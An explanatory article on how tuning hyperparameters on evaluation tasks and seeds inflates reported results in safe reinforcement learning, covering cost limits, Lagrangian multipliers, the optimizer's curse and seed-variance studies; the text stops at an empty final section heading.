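# Hyperparameter tuning on evaluation tasks and inflated results in safe reinforcement learning

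## Constrained reinforcement learning and the settings its authors choose

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores what happened. It repeats this until the episode, which is one run of the task, ends. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of agents that must limit harm while they pursue reward, such as a robot that has to reach a target without hitting fragile objects.

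Papers on safe reinforcement learning usually present a new method with evidence that it earns high reward and keeps harm within some limit. That evidence depends partly on settings that the authors choose and the method does not learn, including how heavily to punish harm and how much harm to allow. When authors choose these settings using the same tasks and training runs whose results they report, the method can look safer or more capable than it would be elsewhere. No study appears to have measured the size of this inflation across safe reinforcement learning as a whole. The existing evidence comes partly from safe reinforcement learning and partly from reinforcement learning in general, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what the settings do.

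### Return, cost and the cost limit

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of the agent taking each available action in each state. Researchers judge a policy by its return, the total reward the agent collects in an episode, usually averaged over many episodes. In safe reinforcement learning, they also track its cost, which is the number of unsafe events in an episode, counted separately from reward.

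The standard way to combine the two is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the problem is

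$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $J(\pi)$ its expected return, $J_C(\pi)$ its expected cost and $d$ the cost limit. A policy whose expected cost is at or below $d$ is feasible.

The limit applies to average cost, so individual episodes can exceed it. A policy that causes no unsafe events in half of its episodes and 50 in the other half has an average cost of 25, which makes it feasible under a limit of 25. Kushwaha and colleagues also describe stricter versions in which the constraint must hold at every step, but most work uses expected cost.

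The customary cost limit of 25 goes back to Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes the suite. In its 18 constrained environments, a point robot, a car or a four-legged "Doggo" has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding things like hazardous patches of floor, vases and moving objects. The layout changes at random with every episode. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the cost, so a limit of 25 permits unsafe interactions on 2.5 percent of steps on average.

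Ray and colleagues deliberately left the cost limit out of the suite and assigned it to "the human designer of the system". But they used 25 in all their own constrained experiments, and later work kept using it. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present a successor suite with more robots and tasks, along with SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms. Their list of settings has a cost limit of 25 for every constrained algorithm it covers.

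Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the constraint strictly below any agent that satisfies it, whatever their returns. In their benchmark, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a method that tries to enforce the constraint at every update, kept 78 percent of the return of PPO, a widely used algorithm that ignores cost, but also 59 percent of PPO's excess cost above the limit. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable penalty to PPO, kept only 24 percent of the return and under 3 percent of the excess cost. PPO-Lagrangian wins easily under the ranking rule, even though it earned less than a third of CPO's return. Because the rule depends on which side of the limit an agent's cost falls, a modest change in measured cost near the limit can reverse a comparison.

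### How a multiplier turns cost into a penalty

Standard learning algorithms maximise one number, so researchers need a way to fold the constraint into the objective. The Lagrangian does this with a multiplier $\lambda$ that is never negative:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d).$$

While $\lambda$ stays fixed, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy. Maximising the Lagrangian is then equivalent to maximising ordinary return with the original reward $r$ replaced by $r - \lambda c$ at each step, so $\lambda$ acts as a penalty weight on the cost $c$.

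Ray and colleagues object to fixed weights because a designer has no way to calculate, before training, which weight will produce the desired level of safety. With too small a weight the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and with too large a weight it may fail to learn anything. Lagrangian methods get around this by moving the weight during training. After each round of learning, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit and applies a rule that OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation of a software library, gives as

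$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(J_C - d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The multiplier rises when cost exceeds the limit and falls when it does not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as "a learned price of constraint violation".

A code example in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* supplies convenient numbers: a limit of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001, a step size of 0.035 and a measured cost of 50. The plain rule gives

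$$0.001 + 0.035 \times (50 - 25) = 0.876.$$

Each unsafe step now takes 0.876 off the agent's reward, where before it took off almost nothing. Suppose that the agent trains under this penalty and its cost drops to 10. The next update is

$$0.876 + 0.035 \times (10 - 25) = 0.351.$$

The penalty for an unsafe step has fallen by more than half because the agent's cost was below the limit. If the cost stayed at 10 for another round, the sum would be −0.174, the rule would set the multiplier to zero, and the agent would train for a while with no safety penalty.

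SafePO also divides the combined objective by $1 + \lambda$, which stops a large multiplier from producing huge policy updates. Cost then has about 47 percent of the weight after the first of these multiplier updates and 26 percent after the second. Ji and colleagues list Adam, which rescales each step, as the optimiser for PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier. Adam would first change the multiplier by about 0.035, whereas the plain rule changes it by 0.875, so the same reported step size could produce very different penalties depending on the optimiser.

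The rule responds late because the multiplier sums up past violations. It is often still high after the cost has come down, and still low when the cost starts to climb again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as what control engineers call integral control, which is prone to oscillating around its target. They add one term that responds to the current violation and another that responds to a rising cost, which leaves the user with two more hyperparameters to choose.

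### Three kinds of setting

A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher chooses and the policy does not learn, and a configuration is a complete set of hyperparameter values. Safe reinforcement learning has ordinary hyperparameters, which any reinforcement learning method needs, and safety-specific ones, which control the penalty. Papers often list the cost limit alongside these hyperparameters, although it is a different kind of quantity. Ji and colleagues give the values below for PPO-Lagrangian.

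| Kind of setting | Examples and values | What a change affects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning hyperparameters | Policy learning rate 0.0003; training batch of 20,000 steps | How the agent learns from experience |
| Safety-specific hyperparameters | Multiplier starting value 0.001; multiplier step size 0.035 | How strongly and how quickly training penalises cost |
| Cost limit | 25 | Which policies count as safe |

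In the original list, the cost limit appears between a learning rate and a clipping coefficient, and Ray and colleagues also call it a hyperparameter. A person does have to set it, but unlike a learning rate, which affects how an algorithm searches for a solution, the cost limit determines what counts as a solution. It should therefore come from the problem, such as how many collisions a warehouse can tolerate, rather than from how many collisions a particular method happens to cause. This matters for evaluation because authors who adjust the limit after seeing results are changing the task as well as the method.

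Safety-specific hyperparameters are part of the method, and authors have to choose them. Stooke and colleagues argue that no single value can suit every task. If two tasks are identical except that one gives ten times the reward, the best policy is the same in both, but the multiplier that produces it must be ten times larger in the task with the larger reward. The multiplier's starting value and step size have to grow with it. OmniSafe's documentation lists the need for different hyperparameters on different tasks as a drawback of Lagrangian methods. According to the documentation, a large starting value or step size can leave the agent with low reward, and a small one can let it violate the constraint. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies one rule in five environments to find the largest multiplier that still leaves the agent most of its return.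 That multiplier was 1 in an environment called DarkRoom and 30 in a point-robot navigation task.

Some safety research sets no explicit limit $d$. Work on side effects, for example, deals with damage that an agent does because its reward includes no penalty for it, such as breaking a vase in its path. One approach subtracts a weighted measure of the agent's impact on its surroundings from the reward. This has the same form as $r - \lambda c$, with the weight acting as a fixed multiplier, so raising it makes the agent disturb less and usually achieve less. When authors choose the weight, they also decide how much damage is acceptable, and readers cannot check that decision against a limit stated beforehand.

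Choosing a penalty weight requires seeing how the resulting policy behaves. Ordinary papers rarely spell this out, but it becomes an obstacle in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent must learn from a fixed record of past behaviour without new trials. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that choosing a fixed multiplier there would typically require validation data from the live environment or trial runs in it, which the offline setting is supposed to do without. Researchers with a simulator can train a policy, check its return and cost, change the weight and try again, often in the same simulator they use for their reported results.

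### Selection leakage

Every training run involves chance, both in the network's initial values and in the actions the agent tries. A number called the seed fixes that randomness, and new seeds give new runs of the same configuration. Selection leakage occurs when researchers choose settings using the same seeds, tasks or cost limits on which they then report results.

Selection leakage occurs when authors see the evaluation scores and keep the configuration that scored well, so information about the test reaches the published result through their choice. This can happen even if the policy never trained on an evaluation episode. In the more familiar kind of leakage in machine learning, test data get into training, as when an image classifier trains on the photographs later used to test it, and the model's parameters encode the answers.

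Training and evaluation are easy to confuse in reinforcement learning because agents are commonly trained and tested in the same simulator. Safety Gym randomises its layouts, so an agent gains little by memorising a route through one room. This doesn't prevent selection on the test task, because authors can still compare fifty configurations on PointGoal1 and publish the best score on PointGoal1. *Deep Policy Iteration with Integer Programming for Inventory Management* (2021) warns against choosing a trained model by its score in a simulator and then reporting its score in that same simulator. It calls for separate runs to select hyperparameters, to train and to evaluate.

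Readers often cannot tell whether a given paper has this problem. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) reports that reinforcement learning papers rarely state which seeds were used for tuning and which for evaluation. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) notes that early work on Atari games set aside five games for tuning and used others for evaluation, but that this practice has become less common and papers now present results on a single set of games.

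*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* uses simple written rules to choose its multipliers without using the evaluation tasks. It sweeps eight values, from 0.3 to 1,000, on a fixed subset of its training tasks. It sets the upper bound at the largest tested value up to which average return stays above 75 percent of what the agent gets with no penalty. For the fixed multiplier used as a comparison, it takes the value with the lowest violation rate among those that do not clearly reduce return. It still makes these choices separately for each environment, so they cannot show how the method would do in an unfamiliar one.

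### Four effects and the checks that expose them

Selection leakage can inflate a result through lucky seeds, a close fit to one task, or a cost limit that suits the method. Unequal tuning, a related problem, exaggerates a new method's advantage over others even when the new method's score is accurate. These effects need different checks, and passing one check is little evidence that a result would pass the others.

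The simplest case is lucky seeds. If researchers try many configurations with three runs each, some will do well partly by luck, and the one with the highest average is likely to be among them. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this bias grows with more configurations and with fewer runs for each. Few runs are normal in safe reinforcement learning, and Ray and colleagues used three seeds. Luck can also change whether a configuration meets the cost limit. One whose true average cost is 27, which is over the limit, may average 24 over three runs and move from below every safe method in the ranking to a place among them. Researchers can expose the effect by rerunning the chosen configuration unchanged on test seeds that weren't used to choose it.

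Rerunning a task with new seeds will not reveal that a configuration suits that task too closely. A multiplier step size might work very well on PointGoal1 with any seed, because it matches the scale of reward and the density of hazards there, but let costs run far over the limit when the robot has to push a box. Applying the same configuration, or the same rule for choosing one, to new tasks can reveal the problem. These tasks should preferably come from a held-out task family, a group of related tasks that nobody looked at until the choice was final. Castro's recommendation that tuning and evaluation tasks should ideally not overlap addresses this problem. Whether a failure on new tasks counts as inflation depends on what the paper claimed. The result stands if the paper claimed only that its method solves PointGoal1, but most papers mean to claim more than that.

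Unequal tuning can make a comparison unfair even when every number in the paper is reproducible. Authors know their own method well and have an incentive to try many settings for it. They may try only a few settings for the baselines, the existing methods they compare it with, or use the default values in the code. The gap in results then partly reflects how much tuning each method received. Ray and colleagues tuned their Safety Gym baselines by hand to reach "reasonable performance" and cautioned readers not to take the results as the best those algorithms could do. A later method that outperforms the published figures may therefore not outperform the same algorithms when they are better tuned.

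The remedy is to tune the baselines as thoroughly as the new method. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends, as a minimum, trying the same number of hyperparameter settings for every algorithm. For example, an algorithm with one hyperparameter gets six values, and an algorithm with two gets three values of one and two of the other, for six combinations. Equal counts make the comparison more even, but they aren't enough to make it fair, since one method could still get six well-chosen values and another six poor ones.

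The cost limit can favour one method over another even when all of them are tuned equally. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) present a method in which the policy chooses a subgoal and a separate planner finds a collision-free path to it, so the policy can maximise reward without a cost multiplier. They evaluated it on Safety Gym's box-pushing tasks with a cost limit of 0 instead of the usual 25. On two of the harder tasks it succeeded more than half the time, about 20 times as often as the strongest baselines with similar safety. They report that the stricter limit made the Lagrangian baselines significantly worse, which they attribute to unstable training.

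One possible reason is the update rule. Cost in these tasks cannot be negative, so with $d = 0$ the term $J_C - d$ cannot be negative either. Under the plain rule, the multiplier can then rise or stay the same, but never fall. Clumsy early exploration drives the penalty up, and careful behaviour afterwards cannot lower it. A limit of 0 is sensible for a robot among obstacles, and a method that can meet it has a real advantage, but the comparison at 0 does not show how the methods would rank at 25 or 5. Testing several limits would show this. Stooke and colleagues, for instance, ran one of the Doggo tasks at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200.

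Tuning is still legitimate. As the reward-scale argument shows, a Lagrangian method with the wrong step size for its task may perform badly for reasons unrelated to the quality of the idea, and finding a better value improves the agent. Suppose that a method earns a return of 10 with default settings, that its authors tune it and report 16, and that the chosen configuration averages 14 over a large number of fresh seeds. Four of the six points are real improvement, which anyone using the same configuration on that task can expect to get. The other two came from picking a configuration whose runs had gone unusually well. If the paper reports only the 16, readers cannot separate the two effects.

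## Why picking the best of several noisy results overstates it

We can use basic probability to estimate how much of a reported score is luck. Suppose researchers try $K$ equally good configurations, each with a true average return of $\mu$. They run each configuration on $n$ seeds and take the mean. If single runs vary around $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $s$, the means vary with a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{n}$, called the standard error. Any one mean is as likely to be too low as too high.

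The highest of the $K$ means is too low only when all of them are, which with ten configurations happens about once in a thousand attempts. If the noise follows a normal distribution and is independent from one configuration to the next, the expected value of the highest mean is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_k \bar{X}_k\Bigr] = \mu + m(K)\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar{X}_k$ is the measured mean of configuration $k$ and $m(K)$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives this kind of maximum from the fact that it lies below some value $z$ only if every draw does. The probability of that is $\Phi(z)^K$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a single draw lies below $z$. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and averaging $z$ over that density gives

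$$m(K) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,K\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{K-1}\,dz,$$

with $\varphi$ the normal density.

The name "optimizer's curse" comes from decision analysis, where a manager estimates the value of several projects and chooses the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the manager should expect the chosen project to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The table uses the paper's values of $m(K)$ and adds the resulting excess in return when $s = 4$.

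| Configurations tried | $m(K)$ | Excess at three seeds | Excess at ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

Halving the excess takes four times as many seeds. Adding configurations keeps increasing the excess, though more and more slowly, and $m(K)$ is about 2.5 at 100 configurations. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* points out that researchers can therefore report ever higher performance for an unchanged algorithm just by trying more settings, so a best score is hard to interpret without knowing how many configurations were tried.

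### A false gain over the baseline

Suppose a new method and a baseline both have a true return of 10 and a spread of 4 across seeds. Researchers try ten equally good configurations of the new method on three seeds each and report the best one, but run the baseline on three seeds with only one configuration. On average, they will report 13.6 for the new method and 10 for the baseline. The apparent 36 percent improvement comes entirely from picking the best of ten noisy results.

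In practice, the untuned baseline often has a second handicap because its settings really are worse. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of actions. On a lunar landing task, DQN with settings tuned for another environment looked much worse than a supposedly new agent, but it improved greatly after retuning. That improvement would persist on new seeds, unlike the 3.6 points above.

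If researchers also try ten configurations of the baseline on three seeds each, both methods' best scores will average 13.6, and the false gain disappears on average. Both scores are still too high, but by the same average amount. In any one comparison, the gap between the two best scores would typically be off by about two points in either direction.

The cancellation also requires both methods to be equally noisy. If the new method has a spread of 6 and the baseline a spread of 4, their excesses are 5.3 and 3.6, so equal tuning gives the noisier new method a false gain of about 1.8. This could easily matter in safe reinforcement learning, where some methods let the multiplier oscillate and others are designed to damp it. Unequal numbers of configurations have a similar effect. If both methods have a spread of 4 and use three seeds per configuration, trying fifty configurations of one and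 ten of the other gives the first a false gain of 1.6.

### When unsafe configurations look feasible

Measured cost is noisy too, but researchers want it to be low, so picking the best result tends to understate the true cost. The same arithmetic gives the chance that an unsafe configuration's measured cost falls under the limit by luck.

Imagine ten configurations that all have a true mean cost of 30, with a spread of 9 across seeds and a cost limit of 25. None of them is feasible. At three seeds the standard error is $9/\sqrt{3}$, or about 5.2, so the limit lies 0.96 standard errors below the true cost. A normally distributed mean falls that low about 17 percent of the time. The probability that at least one of the ten does so is

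$$1 - (1 - 0.168)^{10} \approx 0.84.$$

| Seeds per configuration | Chance that one given configuration looks feasible | Chance that at least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 84% |
| 10 | 4% | 33% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 6% |

With three seeds, researchers whose method never meets the limit would usually find a configuration that appears to meet it. If they reported the one with the lowest cost, its measured average would typically be around 22, which looks comfortably safe. These inputs are invented but not extreme, and Ray and colleagues used three seeds for Safety Gym. No study seems to have measured how often this happens in published work.

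The closest published parallel comes from economics. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes how people systematically overvalue an uncertain prospect when they choose it because its estimate exceeds a threshold, even if it isn't competing with other prospects. With a cost limit, the estimate must fall below the threshold instead, so the same reasoning implies that configurations that pass will tend to have higher true costs than measured.

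The gap between a selected configuration's true and measured costs depends on how much luck it needed to pass. In the example, a configuration with a true cost of 30 that passes at three seeds has an average measured cost of about 22. One with a true cost of 10 would pass almost every time, so selecting for passing would hardly bias its measured cost. The bias is therefore concentrated among configurations near or above the limit of 25. Even a measured cost well under the limit is less reassuring than it seems when it comes from a few seeds and a large sweep. A separate safety test on ten new seeds would reject a configuration with a true cost of 30 about 96 percent of the time.

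### Choosing by return among those that pass

Authors who want to present a strong method usually choose the configuration with the highest return among those whose measured cost meets the limit, rather than the one with the lowest cost. When measurements are noisy, this tends to select configurations whose true cost exceeds the limit, even though it seems to follow Ray and colleagues' safety-first ranking rule.

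Return and cost often conflict in these tasks. A robot that drives straight through a hazardous patch reaches its target sooner than one that goes around, so it gets more reward and more cost. A configuration that teaches the robot to drive straight through may have a true cost above the limit, but if it passes by luck, it will probably have the highest return of those that pass.

Suppose that five of the ten configurations have a true cost of 20 and a return of 10, and the other five have a true cost of 30 and a return of 14. The spread in cost is again 9, and the researchers measure return without error. With three seeds, on average about four of the safe configurations and a little under one of the unsafe ones will look feasible. If the researchers picked at random from those that look feasible, they would choose an unsafe configuration roughly one time in six. If they instead pick the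 one with the highest return, they will choose an unsafe configuration whenever at least one looks feasible, which happens 60 percent of the time. This falls to 18 percent with ten seeds and 3 percent with twenty.

In this example the researchers had five safe configurations to choose from, and more often than not they would have published an unsafe one. They would also have reported a return of 14 when the best feasible return was 10.

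Correlation between the noise in return and the noise in cost can make the problem worse. Some training runs may produce better steering than others, which would raise return and lower cost together. The luck that brings a configuration under the cost limit then also moves it up the ranking. With a correlation of −0.5 between the two errors, a spread of 4 in return and three seeds, a configuration with a true cost of 30 that passes has a measured return about 1.7 points too high on average. For one with a true cost of 20, the excess is only 0.3 points, because it needed much less luck to pass. The unsafe configurations thus gain a lead of 1.4 points over the safe ones even if their true returns are no better.

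Return and cost could also be positively correlated. If a run ends while its multiplier is low, the agent may be taking more risks and collecting both more reward and more cost. An unsafe configuration that passes will then tend to have had unusually cautious runs, so its return will look too low. At a correlation of +0.5, it would be about 1.7 points too low, which partly offsets the advantage unsafe configurations have from their higher true returns. Researchers could check which case applies to their method by plotting return against cost for each seed of one configuration.

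### Unequal configurations, shared seeds and rare failures

Real configurations are not equally good, and their results are not perfectly normal or independent. The direction of the bias does not depend on any of this. Call the configuration with the highest measured mean $a$ and the one that is truly best $b$, and let $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ be their true means. Then

$$\bar{X}_a - \mu_a \;\ge\; \bar{X}_a - \mu_b \;\ge\; \bar{X}_b - \mu_b.$$

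The first inequality holds because no configuration has a higher true mean than $b$, and the second because none has a higher measured mean than $a$. The right-hand side is zero on average because each measurement is unbiased on its own. The left-hand side, the chosen configuration's overstatement, is therefore zero or more on average. Ben-Haim gives this proof, which requires no assumptions about the shape of the noise or how the configurations relate to each other. It covers selection by the highest measured score, without a cost limit.

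The bias is largest when all configurations are equally good. If one is much better than the rest, researchers will nearly always pick it and its score will be about right. *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The excess is 0.85 standard errors when the options are equal, 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard error apart, 0.21 at two and 0.07 at three. Because of a simulation error, the original 2006 article understated the bias that remains when options differ, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a spacing of one standard error. Some teaching material still reprints the old numbers.

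When configurations differ, more seeds reduce the excess both by shrinking the standard error and by making the gaps between configurations larger relative to it. Suppose three configurations are spaced 2.3 points apart in return and the standard deviation across seeds is 4 points. With three seeds, the gap is one standard error and the excess is about 1.2 points. With 27 seeds, the standard error is a third as large, so the same gap is three standard errors and the excess is about 0.05 points.

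The number of configurations in a sweep can be a poor guide to how much its best result is overstated. If seven out of ten multiplier step sizes never produce a useful policy, the overstatement is about what it would be with only the other three. But researchers often start with a coarse search and then try many values close to the best one. Those later configurations are likely to be nearly equal in quality, so luck has the most influence on which one is selected.

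Sharing seeds across configurations reduces the bias to the extent that it makes their errors correlated. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally valuable options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, so the larger one is too high on average. If the errors always coincide, choosing between the options adds no bias. For normal noise with the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair of configurations, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 3.6 points in the first example to 2.5. In the safety example, if the errors of the ten configurations always coincided, the chance of a false pass at three seeds would drop from 84 percent to 17 percent, the same as for a single configuration.

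However, using the same seed numbers may not achieve much of this. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes a case where one seed controls both the agent and its environment. Two agents with networks of different sizes draw a different number of random values when they start up, so the environment then draws a different starting position for each. Separate random streams for agent and environment solve this problem, but even a small change in learning rate can still lead the agent to have quite different experiences.

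Normality is probably the least safe assumption with three seeds. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* reports that around 5 percent of DQN runs on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, performed very badly. A set of ten runs will include none of these failures about 60 percent of the time, and the average will then be too high and the results will look more consistent than they are. According to the same guide, five runs are too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and even 30 can be too few when results are heavily skewed.

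Rare failures are a more serious problem for safety results than the calculation with normal noise suggests. For example, a configuration whose cost is 20 in 95 percent of training runs and 320 in the other 5 percent has a true average cost of 35, well above the limit of 25. With three seeds, there is an 86 percent chance that none of the runs fails, in which case the measured cost would be exactly 20 with no variation. Normal noise with the same mean and spread would give the configuration only a 40 percent chance of appearing to meet the limit. Adding seeds helps slowly, since the configuration would still pass 60 percent of the time with ten seeds and 36 percent with twenty. These probabilities are for a single configuration, before selecting the best of several.

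### Overfitting and overtuning in supervised learning

Much of the direct evidence on this kind of selection comes from supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. The noise there comes mainly from limited data. Researchers choose the hyperparameters with the lowest error on validation data, which they hold back from training, so the chosen values partly reflect the quirks of that data.

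Cawley and Talbot (2010) demonstrated this in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, using artificial data for which they could calculate the true error. They generated 1,000 small datasets of 64 examples and tuned a classifier on each using cross-validation, in which every part of the data takes a turn as the validation set. The validation error kept falling throughout tuning, but the true error began to rise after falling for the first 30 to 40 steps.

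They also measured the effect on published results. On thirteen standard datasets, they compared a common shortcut, tuning once on all the data before splitting them for testing, with a stricter procedure that repeats the tuning inside every split. The shortcut gave a lower error on all thirteen datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on eleven. On a breast cancer dataset, the shortcut made the error look 1.2 percentage points lower, while three competing classifiers, properly evaluated, were within about 0.2 points of each other. The classifier in this experiment had only two hyperparameters, so the problem can occur without an elaborate search.

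Their results also cast doubt on whether equal tuning fully solves the problem. Another shortcut was to tune on the first five splits of the data and use the median values for all the splits. When Cawley and Talbot applied it to two classifiers, it favoured one significantly more than the other on five of the thirteen datasets. They then varied the noise in the tuning procedure and found that the shortcut helped the noisiest version most, by hiding how badly that version did under strict evaluation. This differs from picking the best of several scores, because the median smooths out poor choices. But it raises the same concern as the example with spreads of 6 and 4, that a biased procedure can distort a comparison even when everyone follows it.

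Choosing a configuration with an inflated score may do no harm, for instance when all ten configurations are equally good. But selection can also lead researchers to a configuration that is worse than one they already had. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, 2025) call this overtuning, and use "meta-overfitting" for the gap between validation and test error. Such a gap is necessary but not sufficient for overtuning.

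At each point in a search, the current choice is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Relative overtuning is the test error of the final choice minus the lowest test error among all the choices up to then, divided by the largest improvement in test error over the starting configuration. If the starting configuration has a test error of 20 percent, and the search at some point chooses one with 15 percent but finishes on one with 16 percent, relative overtuning is $1/5$, or 0.2, so a fifth of the available improvement was lost. If the search had finished at 21 percent, the value would be 1.2, and keeping the starting configuration would have given a lower test error.

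Schneider and colleagues applied this measure to seven public collections of tuning results. About 60 percent of runs had no overtuning, and 70 percent lost less than a tenth of the possible improvement. In around 10 percent, the final choice was worse than the starting configuration. This share ranged from almost none to more than half of all runs, depending on the collection.

These percentages leave out the 38.5 percent of runs in which tuning barely improved test performance at any stage, because the measure divides by that improvement. The omitted runs include any in which the search never chose a configuration that tested better than the starting one. Some of these may have ended with a worse configuration than they started with, so the share of harmful searches among all runs could be higher or lower than 10 percent.

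In a closer analysis of 14,400 searches with 500 configurations each, longer searches made overtuning more likely, but the effect levelled off. Larger datasets and repeated cross-validation, which both make validation scores less noisy, reduced overtuning. *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning* (Agbaria, 2026), a bachelor thesis, found a similar pattern in 480 searches on four small language models. Meta-overfitting and overtuning occurred in all 16 combinations of model, task and search method, and both increased over the 30 trials in each search.

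These frequencies do not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, where a few seeds serve as the validation set and researchers with a simulator can always generate more. Testing the chosen configuration on new seeds would correct its inflated score but would not undo overtuning, because the researchers would still have chosen the wrong configuration.

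## Experiments on seeds and tuning in general reinforcement learning

Since 2017, several groups have run experiments on how seeds and tuning affect reinforcement learning results. The early experiments measured how much results vary between seeds without tuning, and later ones looked at what happens when tuning and reporting use different seeds or tasks. All measured return or a score derived from it, and none measured cost.

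### Identical agents that seem to differ

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, used TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, to train the same agent ten times on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. They kept the hyperparameters identical and changed only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce so large a gap, gave a p-value of 0.0016.

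*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) described a similar split slightly earlier. It also mentioned that several known codebases include a routine that searches for the best random seed. Anyone who publishes the result of such a search reports a higher score without changing the method.

Papers of that period rarely used enough runs to reveal the problem. Henderson and colleagues listed seven of them, most of which used three to five runs, and two averaged only their best runs. With networks of the same size, three public implementations of TRPO had average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah, so the strength of a baseline also depended on whose code was downloaded.

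One split of ten runs shows that such a gap can occur, but not how often. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, studied this question with DDPG, another algorithm for continuous control. In their opening example, they ran the same DDPG code on HalfCheetah under two names, "Algo1" and "Algo2", with five seeds each, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). They then took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups at random and tested for a difference. The false positive rate should have been 5 percent. With five seeds per group, it was about 10 percent for a bootstrap test, which resamples the data, and slightly more than 5 percent for Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads.

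These rates apply to one planned comparison, and tuning adds many more. If authors compare ten configurations of a new method with an equally good baseline, using independent tests that each have a 5 percent chance of a false positive, they have about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one. Colas and colleagues recommend correcting for the number of comparisons, which authors can do only if they count the configurations they tried.

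Researchers can also miss a real difference when they use few seeds. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG that explore differently. With five seeds each, the average returns were 3,523 and 4,905, and the difference was not significant in a t-test. They calculated that the test would miss a true gap of that size 51 percent of the time with five seeds and 19 percent with ten. With ten seeds, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the p-value fell to 0.0037.

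The usual formula for the number of seeds that each method needs is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across seeds, $\Delta$ the true difference to detect, and the two $z$ values depend on the error rates that researchers will accept. For a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 20 percent chance of a miss, $2(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2$ is about 15.7. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to using reinforcement learning to refine models that developers have already trained, applies the formula to its own measured spread of about 5 percentage points. A gain of 5 points then takes 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99.

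The formula needs a value for $\sigma$, which a small pilot study tends to underestimate. In an example from Colas and colleagues, a comparison needs 17 seeds, but researchers whose five-seed pilot underestimated $\sigma$ by 40 percent would use only seven. Colas and colleagues advise at least 20 runs in the pilot, which is more than most papers use for their final results.

Variation between seeds is still large in recent work. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a robot simulator that always produces the same next state from the same state and action. Five PPO runs on a hovering task with one shared seed gave learning curves that coincided. With five different seeds, the curves spread widely, although the hardware, the algorithm's settings and the environment's seed stayed fixed. Publishing seeds therefore lets others reproduce a graph exactly, but the graph may not be typical of the method.

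### Uncertainty across a whole benchmark

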